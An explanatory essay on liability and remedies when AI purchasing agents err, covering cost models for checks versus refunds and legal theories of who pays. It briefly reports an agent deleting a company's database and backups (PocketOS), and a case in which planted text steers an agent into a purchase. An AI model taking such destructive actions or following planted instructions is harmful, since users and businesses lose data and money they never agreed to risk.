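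Harm from an honest mistake is probably easier to reverse than fraud data suggest. A fraudster tries to keep the money, which helps explain the 16% recovery rate in Britain. The hotel in versions A and B is easy to find, and a prompt cancellation can prevent much of the loss.

Fraudsters also look for another kind of scam when banks block one, but correcting how an agent reads travel dates will not make it start misreading prices. Displacement should therefore be a smaller problem for versions A and B, where the errors are accidental. It remains serious for version C, where a fraudster chooses the target and can try new wording until an agent follows it.

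The British evidence on carelessness is a poor guide to how users of AI agents would behave. British banks had little reason to advertise the refund rule, whereas an AI provider that promised to cover its agent's mistakes would want every customer to know. Its users would be much more aware of the protection than British bank customers were, and more of them might stop checking what the agent buys.

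The largest difference is that agents' errors can be correlated, since many users rely on the same software. Suppose agents make a million hotel bookings a year at $280 each, and each booking has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong. The expected number of bad bookings is 5,000, worth $1.4 million, and the actual number would rarely differ from that by more than about 150. If instead there is a 0.5% chance each year of a faulty update that spoils every booking, the expected loss is still $1.4 million, but the actual loss is zero in almost every year and $280 million in a bad one.

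Years of low losses would therefore be a poor guide to the risk of a faulty update. Banks can budget for card fraud because it comes from many separate criminals and changes fairly slowly. An AI provider or its insurer has no such record. Unlike a bank, though, the provider can stop all the remaining errors by withdrawing a single update.

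## Whether prevention and reversal replace or support each other

Withdrawing a faulty update prevents more wrong bookings, but users who have already lost money still need refunds. An AI provider has to decide how much to spend on prevention and how much on refunds, and a good refund process might make some checks unnecessary. Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar choice between safety rules, which apply before an accident, and liability, which makes someone pay afterward.

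### Safety rules and liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability and safety regulation as ways of controlling accident risks. Regulation sets the precautions a firm must take. Liability lets the firm choose its precautions but makes it pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Shavell identified four factors that determine which works better. The last column applies them to AI agents.

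| Factor | Liability works better if | A safety rule works better if | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The firm knows more than the regulator | The regulator knows more than the firm | The AI provider has the logs, but a regulator may notice the same fault at several providers |
| Ability to pay | The firm can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed what the firm owns | A startup may be unable to refund thousands of wrong bookings |
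| Chance of escaping a claim | Victims know who harmed them | The harm is hidden or thinly spread | A supplier may never learn that an agent leaked its invoices |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so there are few claims | Compliance is cheap to check | A ruling on a $280 booking can cost more than the room |

Shavell found that actual law broadly fits this pattern, relying mostly on liability for ordinary accidents and on direct rules for serious hazards to health or the environment. AI agents can cause both kinds of harm. A wrong hotel booking is usually easy to trace and cheap to refund, but a leak of medical records may affect thousands of people who never learn which agent caused it.

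Liability prevents harm only if it falls on someone who could have prevented it. A chargeback that takes $280 from the hotel gives the AI provider no reason to fix its agent. Reversal can also reduce the harm itself, for example when another guest takes the canceled room, whereas liability in Shavell's analysis only changes who pays for it.

#### Why both can be better than either

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed mathematically that society often does best by using both. In the model, spending *x* on precautions lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), and an accident causes harm *H*. The ideal spending minimizes the total of precautions and expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. A firm that faces only liability instead minimizes:

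*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*H*, *y*)

A firm spends too little if some victims never make a claim or if the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. A regulator can require more spending, but it has to set one level for all firms because it does not know how much harm each could cause.

Suppose one AI provider's agent can cause $10,000 of harm and another's can cause $70,000. Spending *x* dollars on each job lowers the probability of an accident to 1/(100*x*). Both providers can afford to pay for the harm, but only half of victims make a claim.

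| Approach | Low-risk provider spends | High-risk provider spends | Average cost per job, including harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $10.00 | $26.46 | $36.46 |
| Best uniform rule, no liability | $20.00 | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| Liability alone | $7.07 | $18.71 | $38.67 |
| Rule of $10, plus liability | $10.00 | $18.71 | $38.06 |

The uniform rule makes the low-risk provider spend too much and the high-risk provider too little, while liability alone leaves both spending too little. With liability in place, the high-risk provider already spends more than $10, so the rule only has to correct the low-risk provider's spending, and the best rule falls from $20 to $10. If only one victim in ten made a claim, liability would add nothing and the best rule would return to $20. If every victim made a claim, liability alone would give the ideal result.

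#### When nobody knows what a court will require

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives another reason to combine liability with regulation, which applies even if every victim sues and every firm can pay. The paper studies negligence, under which a firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care.

A firm that cannot predict what standard of care a court will apply has conflicting incentives. It pays the full cost of an extra precaution but might have escaped liability without it, which is a reason to take less care. A little more care might also be enough to satisfy the court and free the firm from liability, which is a reason to take more. Kolstad and colleagues showed that firms take too little care if the uncertainty is large enough and too much if it is small enough.

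Their example of great uncertainty was a new technology, which in the 1980s meant genetic engineering. AI agents are probably in that position now, since no court has said how carefully a shopping agent must read cancellation terms. A minimum safety rule would help by making providers more careful. The best minimum is below the ideal level of care, because liability pushes firms to do more than the rule requires. But the same rule does harm where firms are already too cautious. For example, a provider whose agent asks for too many confirmations would add more of them.

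Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, pointed out that its proof needs mild extra assumptions to be complete. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* extends the case for using both liability and regulation to situations where victims can limit their own exposure but money only partly compensates them, as with serious injuries. Money also only partly compensates someone whose medical record is leaked.

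### Asking first or paying afterward

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways the law can protect something a person is entitled to, such as a plot of land. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the land must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take the land if they pay a value set by a court or other public body. If the entitlement is inalienable, the owner may not sell it.

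An approval prompt resembles a property rule, because the agent can't book a room until the user agrees. Letting the agent book the room and refunding the user for any mistake resembles a liability rule. A ban that no approval can override, such as one on sending patients' records outside a hospital, resembles inalienability.

Asking first would always be best if it took no time or effort, because the owner knows best what the thing is worth to them. Calabresi and Melamed explained why asking can fail, using the example of a town that wants to build a park on land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values their plot at $8,000. The park is worth $10 million to the town and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, but the sale may still fail if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. Asking first is even less practical for accidents, since a driver cannot negotiate beforehand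 with everyone they might hit. An agent's user has no reason to hold out, but each approval takes time, and people who see many prompts start approving dangerous ones.

Paying afterward has a different weakness, which is that someone else has to decide what the loss was worth. In the same example, a landowner with a sentimental attachment to his plot might value it at $12,000 but receive $10,000, like his neighbors. If an agent deletes a family's only copy of its wedding photos, no market price shows what the photos were worth. Asking first is therefore most valuable when the loss is personal.

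Some limits protect people from their own later decisions. Calabresi and Melamed mention Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could not give in to temptation. A user who sets a spending limit that takes four hours to raise does something similar.

### A cost model for one action

A simple model shows how the value of a check depends on how well reversal works. It uses the following quantities for each action an agent takes:

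- *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, and *L* is the loss if it is.
- *d* is the share of harmful actions that the check blocks.
- *f* is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks by mistake, and *v* is the cost of each of these false alarms.
- *r* is the share of the loss that reversal recovers, and *h* is the cost of handling each reversal.

With both blocking and reversal, the expected cost per action is:

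(1 − *p*)*fv* + *p*(1 − *d*)[(1 − *r*)*L* + *h*]

The first term is the cost of false alarms. The second covers harmful actions the check misses, each of which leaves an unrecovered loss and a claim to handle. Setting *d* and *f* to zero removes the check, and setting *r* and *h* to zero removes reversal.

Suppose 1% of actions are harmful and each harmful action causes a $200 loss. The check stops 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Reversal recovers 90% of the loss and costs $15 to handle. In the last column, the action is irreversible and nobody tries to reverse it.

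| Measures in place | False alarm costs $5 | False alarm costs $8 | Irreversible action, $5 false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Blocking alone | $0.65 | $0.80 | $0.65 |
| Reversal alone | $0.35 | $0.35 | $2.00 |
| Both | $0.32 | $0.47 | $0.65 |

If a false alarm costs $5, the check saves $1.35 per action without reversal but only 3 cents with it. Better reversal therefore makes blocking less valuable for a single recoverable action. If a false alarm costs $8, adding the check to reversal costs more than it saves.

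The check is worth adding only if it saves more on harmful actions than it costs in false alarms:

*pd*[(1 − *r*)*L* + *h*] > (1 − *p*)*fv*

In the example, adding reversal lowers the highest false-alarm cost at which the check is still worthwhile from $32.32 to $5.66. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for insuring AI agents, which is to intervene when the expected reduction in claims at least equals the extra cost of intervening.

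Reversal also has a threshold, since it is worthwhile only if the amount recovered, *rL*, exceeds the handling cost. If each case costs $15 to handle, investigating a mistaken $10 purchase loses money, and the merchant may do better to simply refund it.

#### When a correct block causes a loss

The formula assigns no cost to a correct block, but stopping a task halfway can be expensive. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a holding deposit on an apartment. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user forfeits the deposit because the application is incomplete. If correct blocks cost $50 on average, they would add 40 cents per action to the example above, more than the total cost of using both measures.

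Preventing one harm can therefore cause another that needs reversing. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching a remedy, such as releasing a held payment, to the agent's permission, so that another company's agent receives both the remedy and the authority to act. Such a remedy would not recover a forfeited deposit. In such cases, they argue, the system should explain the situation before stopping and let the user choose between losing the deposit and sharing the documents.

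### Combining them across different actions

Most agents take some actions that are easy to reverse and others that are not. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 90 are recoverable purchases and 10 are irreversible, such as sending private files. Each action has a 1% chance of causing a $200 loss, and each false alarm costs $8.

| Policy | Expected cost of 100 actions |
|---|---|
| No checks and no reversal | $200.00 |
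| Check everything, with no reversal | $79.60 |
| Reverse what is recoverable, with no checks | $51.50 |
| Check everything and reverse what is recoverable | $49.90 |
| Check only irreversible actions and reverse the rest | $39.46 |

Reversal without checks leaves $20 of expected loss from the ten irreversible actions. Checking every action prevents most of that loss but adds false alarms on purchases that are cheap to refund. The cheapest policy is to check only the irreversible actions and refund mistaken purchases.

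*Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, also uses both reversal and prevention. It saves the earlier state so that the system can undo local damage that gets past its checks, and it recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

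This division depends on labeling actions correctly. Waghmare and Sufi found that replacing their draft registry with developers' own labels would change whether the software asks for approval for 61 of 481 tools, removing the request for 20 and adding one for 41. In the example, failing to check an irreversible action raises its expected cost from $0.80 to $2.00, while needlessly checking a recoverable one raises the cost only from $0.35 to $0.47. Software should therefore treat an action as irreversible when it is unclear whether the action can be reversed.

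#### Protecting the means of recovery

Some checks make reversal work better by stopping agents from deleting backups. The PocketOS agent's deletion command removed the backups along with the live database. If recovery fails completely in one case out of ten because an agent has deleted the backup, the average recovery rate falls from 90% to 81%, and the cost of relying on reversal alone rises from $0.35 to $0.53 per action.

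A check that guards only the backups can prevent most of that increase. It should cause few false alarms, because agents rarely have a good reason to delete backups. Prevention and reversal support each other here, because protecting a backup is worth more when restoring it would recover most of the loss. Receipts and logs need similar protection because a user may need them to prove a claim.

Reversal can improve blocking in turn. An AI provider can learn from each refund about a mistake that its checks missed, as long as someone records the cause. If a merchant refunds a wrong booking without reporting it, the user's problem is solved, but the provider may not learn about the mistake.

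### Late discovery and shared errors

The recovery rate depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake. Suppose reversal recovers 90% of the loss on the first day but only 30% after three weeks. If users take three weeks to notice, reversal alone costs $1.55 per action. With $5 false alarms, adding the check reduces the cost to $0.56, so the check now saves 99 cents instead of 3. Alerting users promptly could be cheaper if it leads them to act on the first day. If the user never notices the mistake, the recovery rate is zero under any refund policy.

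Averages can also hide errors that many agents share. A check that stops 80% of harmful actions may catch almost every wrong price but miss almost every wrong date. If the check uses the same AI model as the agent, both may misread dates in the same way. A shared error can overwhelm the staff who handle refunds or exhaust the provider's money, which lowers the recovery rate just when many users need refunds. However, refunding users in bulk lowers the handling cost per refund, because one investigation covers everyone.

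Insuring more users does not remove this risk. Xu and colleagues show that if a common failure has probability *q* and raises the average loss by Δ, the variance of the average loss never falls below about *q*(1 − *q*)Δ², no matter how many tasks the insurer covers. For the million $280 hotel bookings described earlier, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the standard deviation of the average loss is about 2 cents per booking if the mistakes are independent and about $20 if one faulty update causes them all.

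Releasing updates gradually can prevent some of the harm and make the rest affordable to reverse. If a provider first gives an update to 1% of users and discovers a fault before going further, a possible $280 million loss becomes $2.8 million, which a large provider could refund. This works only if the provider waits long enough for users to notice the agents' mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also compared insuring losses with preventing them. More accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, which fell only when software also intervened before risky actions. On 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, targeted checks reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They protected as well as a panel of AI reviewers while reviewing 18.8% of runs instead of 51.3%. The dollar amounts come from scenarios based on public incidents, not insurance claims, so the ranking of the policies is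 more reliable than the size of the savings.

### Whose loss the refund recovers

A refund can repay the user in full without recovering any of the loss to society. Suppose the user gets the full $200 back through a chargeback, but the hotel cannot resell the room, and the banks and the hotel spend $15 on the dispute. Each false alarm costs the user $5.

| Measures in place | Expected cost to the user | Expected cost to everyone together |
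|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Blocking alone | $0.65 | $0.65 |
| Reversal alone | $0.00 | $2.15 |
| Both | $0.25 | $0.68 |

The user would prefer refunds with no checks, even though that arrangement is the most expensive for everyone combined. Estimates of *r* based on refunds can therefore make checks look much less useful than they are. British banks, for example, refunded scam victims but never recovered most of that money from the fraudsters.

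The calculation leaves out that a refund may lead the payer to prevent later mistakes, which could make it worthwhile even if it costs everyone $2.15 today. It also leaves out fairness, since a user who did nothing wrong may deserve a refund even if it makes nobody more careful.

### Rollbacks and moral hazard

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems for voiding or undoing what agents do. They call this a rollback, and the term also covers a bank voiding a fraudulent payment. The most obvious use is to protect a user whose agent malfunctions or falls under someone else's control. Rollbacks could also protect other people. For example, if a malicious message spreads from agent to agent, the operator of the messaging system could withdraw it before more agents read it.

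Rollbacks might make some deals possible. Two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards. Each user would then risk less by trading with an unfamiliar agent.

Merchants may resist reversals because they cannot plan well if customers' agents undo orders at unpredictable rates. A hotel that expects 100 guests and loses 20 of them to late reversals has turned away other people it had room for. Reviewing reversal requests also takes staff or computing time. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits outweigh these costs, as the US did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

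Chan and colleagues warn that easy rollbacks could create moral hazard by giving developers less reason to build effective oversight and users less reason to monitor their agents. Whoever runs the rollback system would bear the losses from the resulting mistakes.

Bhatia and Neuman describe how this could happen among developers. Developers want fewer approval prompts because users tire of them. If mistakes are easy to undo, developers may let the agent act on a weaker guess about what the user wants. Bhatia and Neuman present this as an untested hypothesis and note that researchers still debate whether safety measures such as seat belts lead people to take more risks.

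Taking less care can also be sensible. Suppose reading a hotel's terms takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time and halves a 1% chance of a $200 mistake. Reading is worth doing if there is no refund, because it saves the user $1.00 on average, but it saves the user nothing if there is a full refund.

Whether the user should still read the terms depends on the combined cost of a mistake to everyone. If the hotel can resell the room and that cost is $35, reading prevents less than 18 cents of expected loss and isn't worth the time. If the room stays empty and the cost is $215, reading prevents about $1.08. The refund encourages harmful carelessness only in the second case.

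### Deductibles, co-payments and premiums

Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing terms from insurance, so that a rollback might be available only to users who pay a premium, a deductible or a co-payment. A deductible is the first part of a loss, and a co-payment here is a fixed share of the rest. If a firm has a $10,000 loss, a $1,000 deductible and a 10% co-payment, the firm pays $1,900 and the insurer pays $8,100.

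In the hotel example, reading the terms would be worthwhile for the user only if the deductible exceeded $100. A deductible that large would leave the user with more than half the loss from a $200 mistake and no refund on a $15 lunch order. A smaller deductible might still discourage careless claims, but it would not make reading the terms worthwhile.

A deductible makes sense only if the user could have prevented the mistake. In version A, it might persuade the user to read the word "nonrefundable" on the approval screen. In version C, the user may never see the planted text, so a deductible would cost the user money without preventing anything. The same objection applies if a faulty update affects every user at once.

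A flat premium does not reward care, because careful and careless users pay the same. It can also drive careful users away. In Xu and colleagues' simulated insurance market, a single price for everyone overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. Those customers left, and the price rose for the rest. Premiums based on past mistakes would reward care, but an individual who makes 30 purchases a year has too short a record for an insurer to set an accurate price. Such premiums suit AI providers and large firms better.

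Bhatia and Neuman propose that every automatic reversal permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that caused it, even if the reversal worked perfectly. This would give developers a reason to take care without charging anyone. They compare it to aviation, where safety programs record near misses to make the next one less likely. But Chan and colleagues cite aviation as an example of confidential reporting, which makes companies less reluctant to report problems. A permanent penalty could have the opposite effect, because a provider could protect its agent's score by leaving small mistakes uncorrected.

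## Who should bear the loss

A rule has to settle who pays for a loss before deductibles and premiums can adjust each party's share. A court can't order an AI agent to pay damages because software has no legal personhood, according to the US law firm Gamma Law, whose analysis appears in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). The loss therefore has to fall on the user, the bank, the merchant, the AI provider, or a fund or insurer that some of them finance.

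Each party can offer a plausible defense. As FBT Gibbons notes, the merchant filled an order it had reason to trust, and the payment company saw a valid credential. The AI provider can say that its agent stayed within its settings, and the user can say they never meant to allow the purchase.

### What a loss rule should achieve

In 1987, Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin proposed a theory of who should bear losses on consumer payments. They relied on three principles, as Facciolo explains in *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* (2008).

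- **Loss spreading** puts the loss on a party that can absorb it or divide it among many people. Losing $900 may leave one user short of rent, while a bank with ten million customers could cover it for about a hundredth of a cent each.
- **Loss reduction** puts the loss on a party that can do something to prevent it.
- **Loss imposition** keeps the rule cheap to enforce. A hearing on whether a user was careless can easily cost more than a $280 room, whereas a flat rule such as "the user pays the first $50" needs no hearing.

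For payments on an invalid instrument, such as a forged check, Cooter and Rubin favored making the bank pay if only the bank could have reduced the loss. If the customer could have reduced it too, they would split the loss, with a low cap on the customer's share. Either way, nobody would have to prove negligence. The US caps on consumers' liability for unauthorized card payments follow similar logic, and Levitin (2011) defends them at length in *Private Disordering*.

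The theory considers only the bank and its customer. When an agent makes the mistake, another company may have been able to prevent it more easily than either of them.

### The least-cost avoider

The least-cost avoider is the party that could have prevented a loss most cheaply. The idea comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls it the most important book on tort theory in fifty years.

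Suppose reading a hotel's terms takes 50 cents' worth of a user's time, and the AI provider's software can check the terms of every room for 2 cents. The hotel could add another confirmation page, but some shoppers would give up, losing it 30 cents' worth of sales per booking. If the provider bears the loss, it will spend the 2 cents and nobody else has to do anything, whereas a user who bears the loss has to spend 50 cents' worth of time or take the risk.

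Courts usually don't have such figures, but ordinary negligence law requires them to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred a form of strict liability, in which the court asks only who was better placed to make that comparison and act on it. That party pays for the accidents and chooses its own precautions. A court using this test would not have to decide how carefully a shopping agent must read a cancellation policy.

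#### When several parties could have prevented the loss

*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that when either of two parties could have prevented an accident but neither knows the other's costs, blaming the least-cost avoider afterward can lead both to take too little care.

Suppose a type of booking error causes an expected loss of $1 per booking, and either the provider or the user could prevent it with a check. The check would cost the provider 60 cents. The provider believes that half of its users could check for less, in which case a court would blame the user. Its expected liability is therefore at most 50 cents, so it skips the check. A user whose check would cost 70 cents thinks the court is as likely to blame the provider as the user, and skips it too. The expected loss of $1 remains, although the provider could have prevented it for 60 cents.

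Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa describe a "tragedy of common safety", in which each party pays for its own care but the benefit is shared. One of their solutions is to fine a party for skipping a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows. They note that this assumes an ideal regulator, not one that the industry has captured. Another solution is to make the parties share the cost of precautions as well as the benefit.

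Lawmakers could also decide in advance which party bears the loss. If they chose the provider in the example, it would run the 60-cent check, because it would otherwise bear the whole $1. But users would have no reason to check, even those who could do so for 10 cents.

### The user

Leaving the loss with the user has some intuitive appeal because the user picked the agent, gave it the power to spend, wrote the instruction and enjoys the time saved. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, warns consumers that banks take this view. Users can also take some easy precautions, such as giving the agent a separate account with a small balance.

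These points are weaker than they seem. A user can compare agents on price and features but can't check how each one interprets cancellation terms. A user who writes the instruction is responsible for what it leaves out, but the user in version A asked for a refundable room. Neither a $300 balance nor a $300 spending limit would stop the $280 booking.

Facciolo doubts that people can monitor even ordinary accounts. He cites someone who went through his late mother's bank records and found that a pornography website had taken $75 a month for five years without either parent noticing. He argues that payment technology has become too complex, and the volume of information too large, for account holders to police their accounts. Agents that buy more often than their users did would add to both problems.

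Defenders of user liability can reply that people who bear no loss will write vague instructions and dispute any purchase that disappoints them. That is a good reason to give users a small share of the loss, or to exclude complaints about taste from compensation, but it doesn't justify leaving them with the whole loss when the instruction was clear.

A more promising defense relies on user choice. *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems* (Gillette and Walt, 2008) suggests that people might prefer a small menu of payment methods, each with its own default rules on losses. A user could then accept weaker protection in return for a lower price. This works only if the user chooses knowingly, but an agent told to find the lowest price may choose the payment method without asking.

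### The bank

The user's bank can spread losses, screen payments and handle claims, since it already does all three. Facciolo concludes that financial institutions should be responsible for policing payments. He also discusses the legal scholar Ronald Mann's 2005 observation that the law puts most unauthorized losses on the operators of payment systems. Mann attributed this to an assumption that such losses are best prevented by better technology and system design, which only the operators control.

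Mann's explanation supports holding the bank liable when a criminal copies a card, but it suggests that the AI provider should be liable when an agent misreads a request. The bank does not design the agent and ordinarily sees only a $280 payment to a hotel. Lande (2026), writing for the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that AI tools could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E.

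Customers might also suffer if banks had to pay for every agent's mistake. A bank can protect itself by declining payments or freezing accounts, which also affects people whose agents did nothing wrong. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, reports that complaints about account closures have more than doubled since 2017. It cites a 2022 order that required Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to over a million people whose accounts were improperly frozen or closed, largely because of an automated fraud detection system.

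A bank could still refund the user promptly and then recover the money from whichever company caused the mistake, much as the new EU regulation lets a bank recover from a payment initiation service. The user would have one familiar place to complain. However, the bank would bear the loss unless a law or contract gave it a claim against the AI provider.

### The merchant

Merchants often bear the loss now because chargebacks make it easy to take the money from them. Better arguments for making them pay are that they profit from agents' orders, write the terms that agents have to read, and can sometimes keep agents out.

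A US court has strengthened the last of these arguments for large platforms. In March 2026, it granted a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged in to users' Amazon accounts at their request. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the court found that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. The case then went to an appeals court. If the ruling stands, a platform that lets agents in has arguably accepted some of the risk. A small hotel has less choice, because an agent that fills in its booking form may look like any other visitor.

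Merchants object that they did what the customer's software asked. The Merchant Risk Council, an industry body, expects honest mistakes, confusion and buyer's remorse to be a bigger problem than traditional fraud. A hotel that has already stated its terms clearly has no useful way to stop an agent from misreading them, so charging it for the mistake would not help prevent the next one.

Merchants are much better placed to reduce a loss after the mistake. If the hotel can resell the $280 room for $200, canceling the booking leaves only an $80 loss. A sensible rule would make the hotel cancel and try to resell, then let it claim the remaining $80 from the AI provider. The hotel should bear the whole loss only if it caused the mistake, for instance by hiding its cancellation terms.

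Merchants that have to absorb these losses will pass some of the cost on to all their customers. Levitin wants tougher antitrust enforcement against card networks' restrictions on merchants' prices, so that the price of each payment method reflects its cost, including fraud. Without those restrictions, a hotel could charge more for bookings by agents that cause many disputes.

### The AI provider

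At the Clearing House conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. Several facts support this position:

1. The provider decides how the agent interprets requests, which checks it runs and when it stops to ask.
2. It can see mistakes across all its users. One person who gets the wrong room may blame bad luck, but the provider can find the same error in 500 bookings.
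3. It can correct that error for everyone with a single update.
4. It can spread the cost. If 0.5% of bookings go wrong and each mistake costs $80 after the hotel resells the room, a charge of 40 cents per booking would cover the losses.

The first point is weaker when one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third runs the wallet. A rule could avoid this problem by making the company that offers the agent to the user pay first and letting it seek repayment from its suppliers. The fourth point is weaker for a startup, particularly if one faulty update causes thousands of mistakes at once.

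The most serious objection is that a provider can't know everything a user wants. If it has to pay for every disappointing purchase, its agent may ask for approval so often that the agent becomes useless. The attorney's position partly avoids this problem because the provider would pay only when its agent exceeds the user's instructions. The provider would pay in versions A and B, where the user stated the limit. It's unclear whether it would pay for the flight with a one-hour connection, since the user never mentioned connections.

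Liability may lead providers to improve their agents. Past changes in liability led merchants and banks to alter their practices, and providers control their agents more directly than banks control fraudsters. Some people in the payments industry are doubtful, however. Attendees at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium speculated that regulators may not be able to bring about the best behavior by shifting liability. The Electronic Transactions Association's *ETA 2026 Federal Policy Priorities* (2026) calls for a "balanced liability framework" for the companies that develop and deploy AI, but doesn't specify the balance.

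Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a provider should pay for mistakes that it could not reasonably have prevented. Donald Hawthorne of the law firm Carter Ledyard asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Under negligence law, a careful provider pays nothing and the user bears the loss. Under strict liability, the provider would pay for these mistakes too, which would give it a reason to look for safeguards that courts have not yet considered. Strict liability would also discourage the provider from offering agents for tasks where the likely losses exceed the benefit.

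### A shared fund or an insurer

A fund could pay users when nobody can establish who was at fault, or when the responsible company has run out of money. British motor insurers jointly finance a similar scheme, a bureau that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers.

The nearest proposal for AI agents is more modest. A participant in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium suggested that US states license AI providers and require surety bonds, under which another company pays consumers if the provider fails to. A $1 million bond would cover about 3,570 wrong bookings at $280 each. That is plenty for scattered mistakes, but a faulty update that affected 5,000 users would exhaust it.

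A fund financed by a flat levy has the same weakness as a flat insurance premium. Suppose two providers make the same number of $280 bookings, and one gets 0.2% of them wrong while the other gets 1% wrong. Mistakes cost 56 cents per booking at the first provider and $2.80 at the second. The levy would charge each of them $1.68 per booking, so the careful provider would pay three times the cost of its own mistakes and the careless one would pay too little.

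The fund, or a private insurer, could instead charge each provider according to its record. A fund with thousands of claims can compare providers statistically, without holding a hearing to decide fault for each booking. The fund or insurer would need reserves or outside backing for errors that harm many users at once.

### Suing the AI provider

US law already gives users several possible claims against an AI provider. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz discusses contract, agency law, negligence and product liability in an analysis that PYMNTS summarizes.

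| Claim | What the hotel user would argue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The provider promised an agent that follows instructions | The terms may cap or exclude liability |
| Agency law | The provider acted for the user and disobeyed | Courts have not settled whether the provider owes the duties of a human agent |
| Negligence | The provider lacked reasonable safeguards | Industry standards are still forming, and the loss is purely financial |
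| Product liability | The agent had a defective design or inadequate warnings | The loss is purely financial |

A human agent owes the client loyalty, care and disclosure. A travel agent who booked the wrong kind of room despite a written instruction would probably have to pay for the mistake. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is unclear whether AI tools count as agents in this legal sense. If they don't, a provider could legally favor merchants that pay it over its users.

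The best-known use of agency law against an AI company is a case against Workday, which sells hiring software. A court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. That theory helps outsiders, such as rejected applicants, sue the software company directly. The hotel user's complaint is different because the agent was acting for the user.

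California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law does not create a new right to compensation, so a user seeking compensation still has to establish one of the claims in the table.

#### Purely financial losses

In most US states, product liability law covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, but not purely financial losses, which courts generally leave to contract law. Negligence law has similar limits. A user who loses $280 on a hotel room has no injury or property damage, so a contract claim against the provider is usually more realistic.

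The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a similar gap, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defect does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

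The directive would therefore not help with any of the three hotel mistakes. It could help a family if a defective agent deleted their only copy of the wedding photos, but it would not have helped PocketOS, because the lost database was business data. National law can still allow other claims, such as one for breach of contract.

#### Small claims and agents without a provider

Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. A user with a 60% chance of recovering $280 should spend no more than $168 on the case, which buys little of a lawyer's time. Rubin argues in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law* that when the law relies on private lawsuits, consumers often don't sue at all, and merchants will usually outspend those who do. An AI provider can likewise outspend a user, and may spend thousands of dollars defending a $280 case because losing could encourage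 many similar claims.

Together, the 5,000 users affected by one faulty update would have $1.4 million at stake, enough to interest a lawyer. But an arbitration clause can send each of them to a separate private hearing. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that such clauses may block significant relief under contract, tort or agency law. Rubin's remedies include making the losing company pay the consumer's legal fees and having a public authority enforce consumers' complaints.

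Users who build or run their own agents may have nobody to sue. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The association points out that in the US, it is unclear whether product liability law suits cases where the user trained the tool that made the mistake.

### American Express's promise

American Express has offered to pay for agents' mistakes without waiting for the law to change. In April 2026, it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, a future benefit that will cover charges resulting from errors by registered AI agents. By November, Kiplinger described the company as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

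The conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are fairly strict:

- The user must pay with a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The AI provider must have registered the agent and connected it to the company's developer kit.
- The agent must have sent American Express a record of what the user wanted, which the user has authenticated.
- The purchase must differ from that record.
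- The user must first try to return the purchase to the merchant, where possible.

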